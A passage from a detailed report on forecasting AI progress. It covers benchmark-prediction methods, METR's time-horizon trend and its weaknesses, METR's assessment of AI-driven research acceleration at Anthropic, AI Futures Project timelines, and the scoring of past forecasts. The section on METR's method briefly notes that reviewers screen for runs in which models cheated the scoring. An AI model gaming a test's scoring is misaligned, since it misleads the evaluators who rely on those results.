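By choosing which models to evaluate instead of testing thousands, Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundary curves at about 20 percent of the testing cost, and at 5 percent on some tasks. A forecaster could redraw the boundary every few months to see whether it has moved.

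### Six methods compared

Apollo Research compared six methods of predicting a model's benchmark score. Each method started from either compute or release date, and predicted the score directly or predicted the model's general capability first and converted that into a score. The measure of general capability was either the first principal component of the models' other benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

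For the two-step methods, the researchers fitted a straight line from date or compute to capability, using only models that were the best so far. They then fitted a sigmoid from capability to benchmark score, using all the models. To test each method, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted the method to the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the leading models in the next group. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared) over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

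| Route to the score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best methods for predicting leading models' scores start from the release date. Leading models tend to combine the newest techniques with the most compute, and the date captures both. In a separate test on all models, the date alone was the worst predictor, because companies release weak and strong models in the same month. The comparison of methods for leading models is fragile, since there were few such models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months.

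Apollo Research used the second-best method, which predicts Elo from date and then scores from Elo, for its real forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. It made these forecasts, the low- and high-elicitation ones for January 2026 mentioned earlier, in early 2025.

| Benchmark | Low | High | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 79.2% (November 2025), 80.8% (February 2026), 87.6% (April 2026) |
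| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 100% (by June 2026) |

*The November Revolution* (2026) gives the November result, which is for Claude Opus 4.5. The later two results are for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The high forecast for coding was therefore 6 to 8 points too high in January, and models reached it about three months late. An error of that size is normal for this method, judging by its backtest. The low forecast is harder to judge because it was for Apollo Research's own simple scaffold, and these results came from better scaffolds.

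On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, the forecast was too cautious. Apollo Research expected agents to score 90 percent in December 2026 with good elicitation, and its 95 percent interval began in April 2026. *Benchmark Update* (2026), a secondary source, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 100 percent by mid-June, at least five months ahead of the central estimate. That doesn't show what agents scored in January, but it makes 66 percent look low for that month.

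The third forecast was for RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts. Apollo Research predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and gave December 2026 as its best guess for reaching 1, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That date range is almost eight years wide, so hardly any result could have contradicted it. The January prediction is more precise, but checking it would require a result from that month with a comparable scaffold.

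Apollo Research had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models. That may explain why its Cybench forecast was too low, but it can't explain why its SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high. That error may come from assuming that scores can reach 100 percent. If some tasks are faulty, progress will slow earlier than the curve predicts.

### When to forecast each skill separately

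A single general factor is good enough for questions about broad progress, such as how far another company is behind the leader. It is also reasonable for a single benchmark if the benchmark has scores from many models and they lie close to the fitted curve. To check, a forecaster can hide the newest models' scores on that benchmark, predict them from the general index, and group the errors by developer. If the errors are small and look random, a separate forecast would mostly add noise because it would use far fewer scores.

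If one developer's models always differ from the forecast in the same direction, the forecast for its next model should correct for that. Fable 5.1 is 3 points higher on the software index than on the general index. If earlier Claude models show a similar gap, and the overall forecast for the next Claude model is 170, then 173 is a better starting point for predicting its coding scores. The adjustment should be smaller if it is based on only one or two models, because part of the gap is then probably chance.

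Skills that developers train for directly need their own forecasts even when the past fit is good, because a company that puts most of its reinforcement learning into one subject can break the correlation between skills within a single release. Dangerous capabilities also need separate forecasts, because an average error of a few points across all subjects doesn't help a safety team if the forecast for cybersecurity is off by seven months.

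Some skills have too few benchmarks for a separate index. Epoch AI requires at least two in a subject before it publishes one, and even with two, chance can affect the result a lot. For these skills, a forecaster can take the central estimate from the general index and widen the range by the largest gap seen between general and specific scores in better-tested subjects.

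## Extending capability trends into the future

In Apollo Research's comparison, the best forecasts of leading models' scores started from the release date. To look further ahead, a forecaster can plot a measure of capability against models' release dates, fit a line and extend it. Benchmark percentages work poorly for this because they cannot exceed 100. METR's time horizon, the best-known trend of this kind, measures capability in hours of human work, which have no upper limit.

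### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a collection of tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the professionals have the right skills but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurements for 29 percent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

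To test a model, METR chooses a scaffold using a small development set, then has the model attempt each task in a larger test set six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. METR then fits a curve to the results:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a − b × log2(t)

Here t is the time a task takes people, and p is the model's chance of success. Stronger models have a higher a, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, so its base-2 logarithm is a/b. At 80 percent success the log-odds are 1.39, so the logarithm is (a − 1.39)/b.

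A model with a = 0.6 and b = 0.6, with t in hours, has a 65 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35 percent chance of completing a four-hour one. Its 50 percent horizon is 2 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes. Both horizons come from the same two constants, so the 80 percent horizon is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) notes that getting better at very long tasks can shorten a model's 80 percent horizon, because the curve becomes flatter.

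A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

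The time people take to complete a task is useful for forecasting because it predicts well whether AI agents will succeed at it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing together many actions than with the skills each step requires.

### From a seven-month doubling to 3.6 months

On a graph of the logarithm of the horizon against release date, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected or removed faulty ones, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

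| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure for the new suite uses old estimates for the three earliest models. Most of the fall from 196 to 89 days comes from leaving out older models, from a period when progress was slower. The rest comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. This made the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed.

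Forecasters therefore had to decide how much history to use. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had cut their doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because of METR's new suite.

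In November 2026, METR changed the tasks again, adding much longer and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). This doubling time is about half the original estimate but longer than January's estimate of 89 days, so these figures don't show that growth sped up during 2026.

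If the trend continues, the horizon after m months will be the current horizon multiplied by 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months. The table starts from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 39 hours |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 83 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 121 hours |
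| 89 days | 17-fold | 206 hours |

Starting from 12-hour tasks, a doubling time of 7 months gives a forecast of one working week after one year and 129 hours, or three working weeks, after two. A doubling time of 3.6 months gives three working weeks after one year and about 1,220 hours, or seven months of full-time work, after two. The time needed to reach a target task length is the doubling time multiplied by log2(target/current). Going from 12 hours to 160 hours, about a month's work, takes 3.7 doublings, which is 26 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one.

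### Why the measure weakens at the top

The 12-hour starting point is itself very uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, so even if the doubling time were known to be 3.6 months, the date when models reach any given horizon could move by 13 months.

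The upper limit is so high because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find where its ability ends, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR's Joel Becker told Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the January suite nearly saturated weeks after its release, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

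Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but measuring how long people take to complete them is hard. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take eight hours or more. Lee points out that at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results allowing for uncertainty in these times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 percent. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or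 down but keeps its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts every forecast date by a little over four months.

An error that grows with task length would also change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, its human completion times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for easy ones. Recent models' horizons would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the plot shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

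Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with the scale. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

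Part of the rapid growth in 2024 may come from models crossing this flat stretch, since GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of about 40 minutes. The crossing wouldn't explain later growth, because the leading models' horizons have been well above 30 minutes since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

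Developers' training choices could also change the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, and that most were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning jobs, which AI companies deliberately train for. One or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Larger suites reduce the effect of any single task, but not the effect of companies training on the same kinds of work.

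### Tasks that need judgement

For its November update, METR also tested models on work that a program can't easily check. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

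Reinforcement learning may explain part of this difference, because working code is much easier to reward than a good choice of research direction, whose value may not be clear for months. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

These results limit what a forecaster can conclude from the time horizon. A horizon of 121 hours would mean that models complete about half of the well-specified software tasks of that length. We could infer little from it about a three-week project in which someone has to decide what is worth building. The evaluation-design task also has the floor problem described earlier, which METR could reduce by grading each design on several qualities.

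### Has growth already passed its turning point?

Ge and colleagues (2026) fitted METR's time horizons with a sigmoid instead of an exponential and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed. If they are right, growth should have been slowing since that point. They made this argument in February 2026, so it can be tested against later models.

If the horizon in hours follows a sigmoid, its turning point is halfway to the ceiling. The best model at the start of February 2026, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about 6 hours, so if the turning point had already passed, the ceiling would be at most about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached roughly that level the same month, but the wide interval around its estimate makes it a weak test. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is much harder to reconcile with such a ceiling. If the logarithm of the horizon follows the sigmoid instead, doublings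 should at least take longer after the turning point, and METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no sign of that. METR used different tasks in November, so the comparison isn't exact, but the evidence is clearly against a turning point before February 2026.

A later turning point is still possible. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, and METR explains that small changes in the data at that stage can lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and because an exponential matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Those are good reasons to use an exponential for the next few doublings. To judge whether growth will slow down after that, a forecaster has to look at what is causing the growth.

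### Benchmark tasks and work inside companies

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations like these greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on work inside the companies. Naam uses this data to find the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success, and compares it with METR-style horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. For matching models, the index-based horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable model on 1 September 2026, the index-based estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

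The two sides of this comparison measure different things. The longer horizons are estimated from an index rather than measured by running the models on METR's tasks, so an error in the conversion would appear as a gap between benchmarks and reality. The ratio for OpenAI also quadruples when Naam switches from matching models to the estimated frontier.

The tasks also differ. METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, while work inside a company often depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and unclear goals. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, so a gap of 33 or 41 times is within that range. The human times may not be comparable either, because a task will seem shorter if a company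 counts how long its own employees need than if it times freelancers new to the project.

Naam's critics also raise the problem of impossible tasks, which can greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. Suppose that 15 percent of employees' requests can't succeed, perhaps because they lack necessary information. A model then has to succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. This reduces the 80 percent horizon of the model in the earlier example from 24 minutes to 5. If 20 percent of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent at any task length.

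A forecast depends heavily on whether the gap is constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or almost three years if it is seven months. But Naam reports that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the benchmark trend will be a poor basis for predicting even whether the gap will be growing or shrinking a year from now.

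Four months, though, is only long enough for about one doubling at the predicted rate. Employees may also give harder or vaguer work to better models, which would hold down the success rate while the models improve. Naam's ratios show that someone forecasting the automation of a company's work should start from that company's data, if they exist, and use the time horizon mainly for well-specified tasks. The ratios don't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

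### Why the line may bend

Horizons have grown partly because of increases in computing power. Those increases could slow if the next one costs more than investors will pay or needs more electricity or chips than suppliers can deliver.

Reinforcement learning may have temporarily sped up capability growth. A developer that raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1 to 50 percent gives it 50 times as much compute without a larger budget. The developer can't repeat this increase, because the share can only double once more. If such a shift caused much of the fast growth since 2024, the doubling time could lengthen again as the share levels off.

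AI could also speed up its own development by helping researchers write code, choose experiments and analyse results. Better models would then shorten the time to the next improvement, and the line would curve upwards. Even a slight curve matters over a long period. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, takes 7.4 doublings. At a constant 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 27 months. The total falls to 19 months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and rises to 37 months if each takes 10 percent more.

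Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, cite disagreement about this curve as a reason not to rely on time horizons alone. They work for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, and had used time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. It is also unclear what time horizon such an AI would need. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought it would need from three years to one.

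They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that the speedup was twofold, that it would be twentyfold with an automated coder, and that the speedup minus one doubled every five months. The speedup minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. This method avoids the uncertain horizon requirement, but its speedup estimate is also uncertain, because much of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' employees, who may overestimate the speedup.

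### METR's assessment at Anthropic

Outsiders have rarely been able to check whether AI is already speeding up a developer's progress. METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August 2026, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

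METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's version of the capability index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

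Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026 with no lasting change in pace.

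The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers can compare the measured growth with public scores but have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure.

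Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster training methods would have to improve to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of training methods. If the two used to contribute equally to growth and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods have to improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to contribute two thirds of growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

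Finding better methods takes research labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress depends on the square root of each. To make methods improve two to three times as fast with the same compute, labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy improvements run out sooner when research moves faster.

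Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close to the ninefold speedup calculated for a threefold improvement. The agreement is only modest support, because employees may overestimate the speedup and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same improvement would need only a fivefold speedup.

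### The AI Futures Project's shorter forecasts

METR's assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They also forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

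Their update compares several extrapolations:

| Trend or model | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Self-reported speedup of researchers | mid-2028 |
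| The project's full model, limited to cases that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first four forecasts leave out further acceleration from automation, so they would be too late if everything else in them were right. The full model includes this acceleration, but its forecast becomes later when Lifland and colleagues also require the AI speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

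The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and the full model's date depends directly on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's recent growth turns out to be a one-off jump, most of these forecasts will be too early.

Another reason for caution is that three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup of 1.7 or more by November. The model may be wrong, but so surprising a measurement may also be too high, particularly since its plausible range is so wide. At the low end of METR's range, total progress would be 1.3 times as fast and AI's contribution only about 1.2, which would call for a much smaller change in the forecast. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for their model's error and reached no firm conclusion. Until the cause is clearer, a forecaster could give separate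 dates for speedups of 1.2 and 1.7, with a probability for each, and revise the probabilities as new models' scores arrive.

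## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

The AI Futures Project could tell how much METR's November estimate had surprised it only because it had written down its own probabilities three months earlier. People without such a record tend to remember expecting roughly what happened. By late 2026, enough written AI forecasts could be checked to show what forecasters get right and in which direction they usually err.

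### How to score a forecast

A forecast should be on record before the result, and its terms should specify which test, version and date count. Setting clear terms is hard even for professionals. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts each month, along with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and a sample of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, dropped one question, about AI in schools, because panelists had understood it in opposite ways.

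Another question asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI. The average expert answered 23 percent, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because someone who is certain that 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid progress" is also certain that most won't. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

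LEAP panelists usually give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. The range between those percentiles should contain the result half the time, which one can check by counting over many questions. Coverage alone doesn't reward precision, though. A forecaster could get exactly 50 percent by giving a range of 0 to 100 on half the questions and an absurd range on the rest. The interval score fixes this by penalising width as well as misses:

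interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the result

The interval score is the width of the forecast range plus 2/α times the distance from the range to the result, where α is the probability that the forecaster gives to results outside the range. The distance is zero if the result is inside the range, and lower scores are better. Here α is 0.5, so each percentage point outside the range adds 4 to the score. For the best FrontierMath score on 1 January 2026, the experts' typical range was 23.3 to 41.3 percent and the public's was 20 to 35 percent. The result was 40.7 percent, which is inside the experts' range and 5.7 points above the public's. The experts therefore score 18.0, the width of their range, and the public scores 15 + 4 × 5.7, or 37.8. A range of 0 to 100 percent would have contained the result but scored 100 because of its width.

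These numbers mean little without a baseline, such as the recent trend continued, scored on the same questions.

### Why backtests flatter a method

In a backtest, the method can't use later data, but the person who designed it has already seen that data. Someone who tries ten formulas on the same history and publishes the best one has tuned the method to the answers, as an evaluator does by choosing a scaffold on the test tasks. The designer also knows which benchmarks remained useful and that progress continued. If the forecaster is a language model, its training data may contain the results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that most claims of AI matching the best human forecasters are based on questions that had already been resolved, and that nobody has reliably reproduced these results in live contests.

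*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2023) was an early backtest of forecasts based on compute, using 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Like the model ladders, it predicted the loss first and then converted it into a score. Its predictions of the average score over a large collection of tasks missed by 6 percentage points on average across a tenfold increase in compute.

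Single tasks were much less predictable. Errors were below 10 percent on more than half of them but far larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks. A safety team forecasting one dangerous ability should expect errors closer to those on single tasks than to the 6-point average.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

A test is more convincing when the forecasts were recorded before the outcomes were known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

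| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
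| Americans who call technology the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 40. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, which helped some respondents, because o3 had already reached 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath. A forecast of no change from those higher scores would still have missed by 30 points.

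The Cybench forecast was the worst of the four. Some respondents stressed how hard the test was but did not extrapolate the trend in scores, and others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. It implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an August number for OpenAI. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and the same growth from there would have given $22 billion. In proportional terms, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the miss, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

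These respondents were far from typical, since half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines sooner forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected them later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence that anyone's long-range views are right.

### What the LEAP panel expected

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked panelists about FrontierMath's first three tiers and showed them a best score of 19 percent. The brackets contain the typical 25th and 75th percentiles.

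| Group | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% (23–41) | 55% (38–70) | 75% (52–93) |
| Public | 27% (20–35) | 38% (28–50) | 50% (36–65) |
| Result | 41% | 94% by September 2026 | |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts. The first expert forecast was 10 points too low, but the result was still just inside the range. Models later passed the top of the experts' range for 2031, more than four years early.

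A straight line through earlier scores would have predicted the results better than the median expert did. The best score had risen from 1 percent for a model of June 2024 to 19 percent in April 2025, and a line through those two points gives 34 percent for January 2026 and 77 percent for January 2028. The median expert's forecast was below this line, which implied that progress would slow almost immediately.

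The 94 percent comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who was on the panel, recalls forecasting 32 percent for the end of 2026, which would be a miss of more than 60 points. But LEAP had no question about that date. Its earliest date was 1 January 2026, and the median expert's forecast for that date was very close to 32 percent, so Todd probably wrote the wrong year. The actual miss would then be about 9 points. The 94 percent should be compared with the forecasts for 2028, which were still far too low.

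Even that comparison depends on which version of the problems is used. Under LEAP's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute will try to have models tested on the original version. The June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. In the extreme case where all of those errors had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a model that solved every problem would score 58 percent on the original version. The experts' forecast of 55 percent for 2028 would then look very accurate under LEAP's rules, even though the experts had underestimated what models can do.

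In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April.

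The old seven-month doubling time gives 3.4 hours at the end of the year, exactly the experts' median. Doubling every 131 days, METR's estimate for the years since 2023, gives 5.8 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. Further out, the experts expected slower growth than either trend, with even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, so if that took three years, each doubling would take about two and a half years. The measured trend showed no sign of such a slowdown, though one can argue for it on other grounds.

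The experts also underestimated progress in programming. They expected a best score of 14 percent for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, but GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented there that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The standard error is therefore about 12 percentage points, so the size of the underestimate is uncertain.

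### Cotra's predictions for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the year had apparently happened within weeks. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours.

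The correction may prove too large. In November, METR used its new tasks to put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours. That is well above Cotra's first median but at the edge of the original range, and reaching 100 hours by the end of December would take another 1.3 doublings. The February estimate was too uncertain to support such a large revision on its own, though METR's change of tasks makes the comparison with November inexact.

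Cotra's forecast for Epoch AI's capability index has been more accurate. In January the top score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra predicted 169, which continues that trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, close to the trend line.

Cotra also forecast whether AI would manage ten tasks by the end of the year, giving each of five easier tasks an 80 percent chance and each of five harder ones a 20 percent chance. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by mid-August AI had completed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem in the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was close to producing a coherent four-minute video, and whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed one, publishable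 research in mathematics, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

Cotra's overall impression was that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected. The tally is less clear, since three or four successes by August is not far ahead of the pace needed to reach the five expected by December. The mathematics prediction was also worded ambiguously. Cotra had asked for a publishable paper written from scratch, and critics replied that AI could find the proofs but not explain them well enough. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, but hadn't specified whether the proofs or the explanations mattered.

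### Open problems in mathematics, and "AI 2027"

The largest error on record concerns mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Formal validation of the Millennium Prize solution could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

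LEAP's experts were closer, with a median probability of 60 percent that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave only 7 percent for December 2027. On the simplest version of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), Todd's forecast will score 0.86 if the solution is confirmed, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. One bad score can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated, since events with a 7 percent chance do sometimes happen, but this one was part of a pattern of forecasts that were too low.

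"AI 2027", a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes an unusually fast path to superhuman AI, which many readers thought extreme. Todd cites the project's own assessment that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, two years of events in the scenario would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue has grown faster than predicted. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year.

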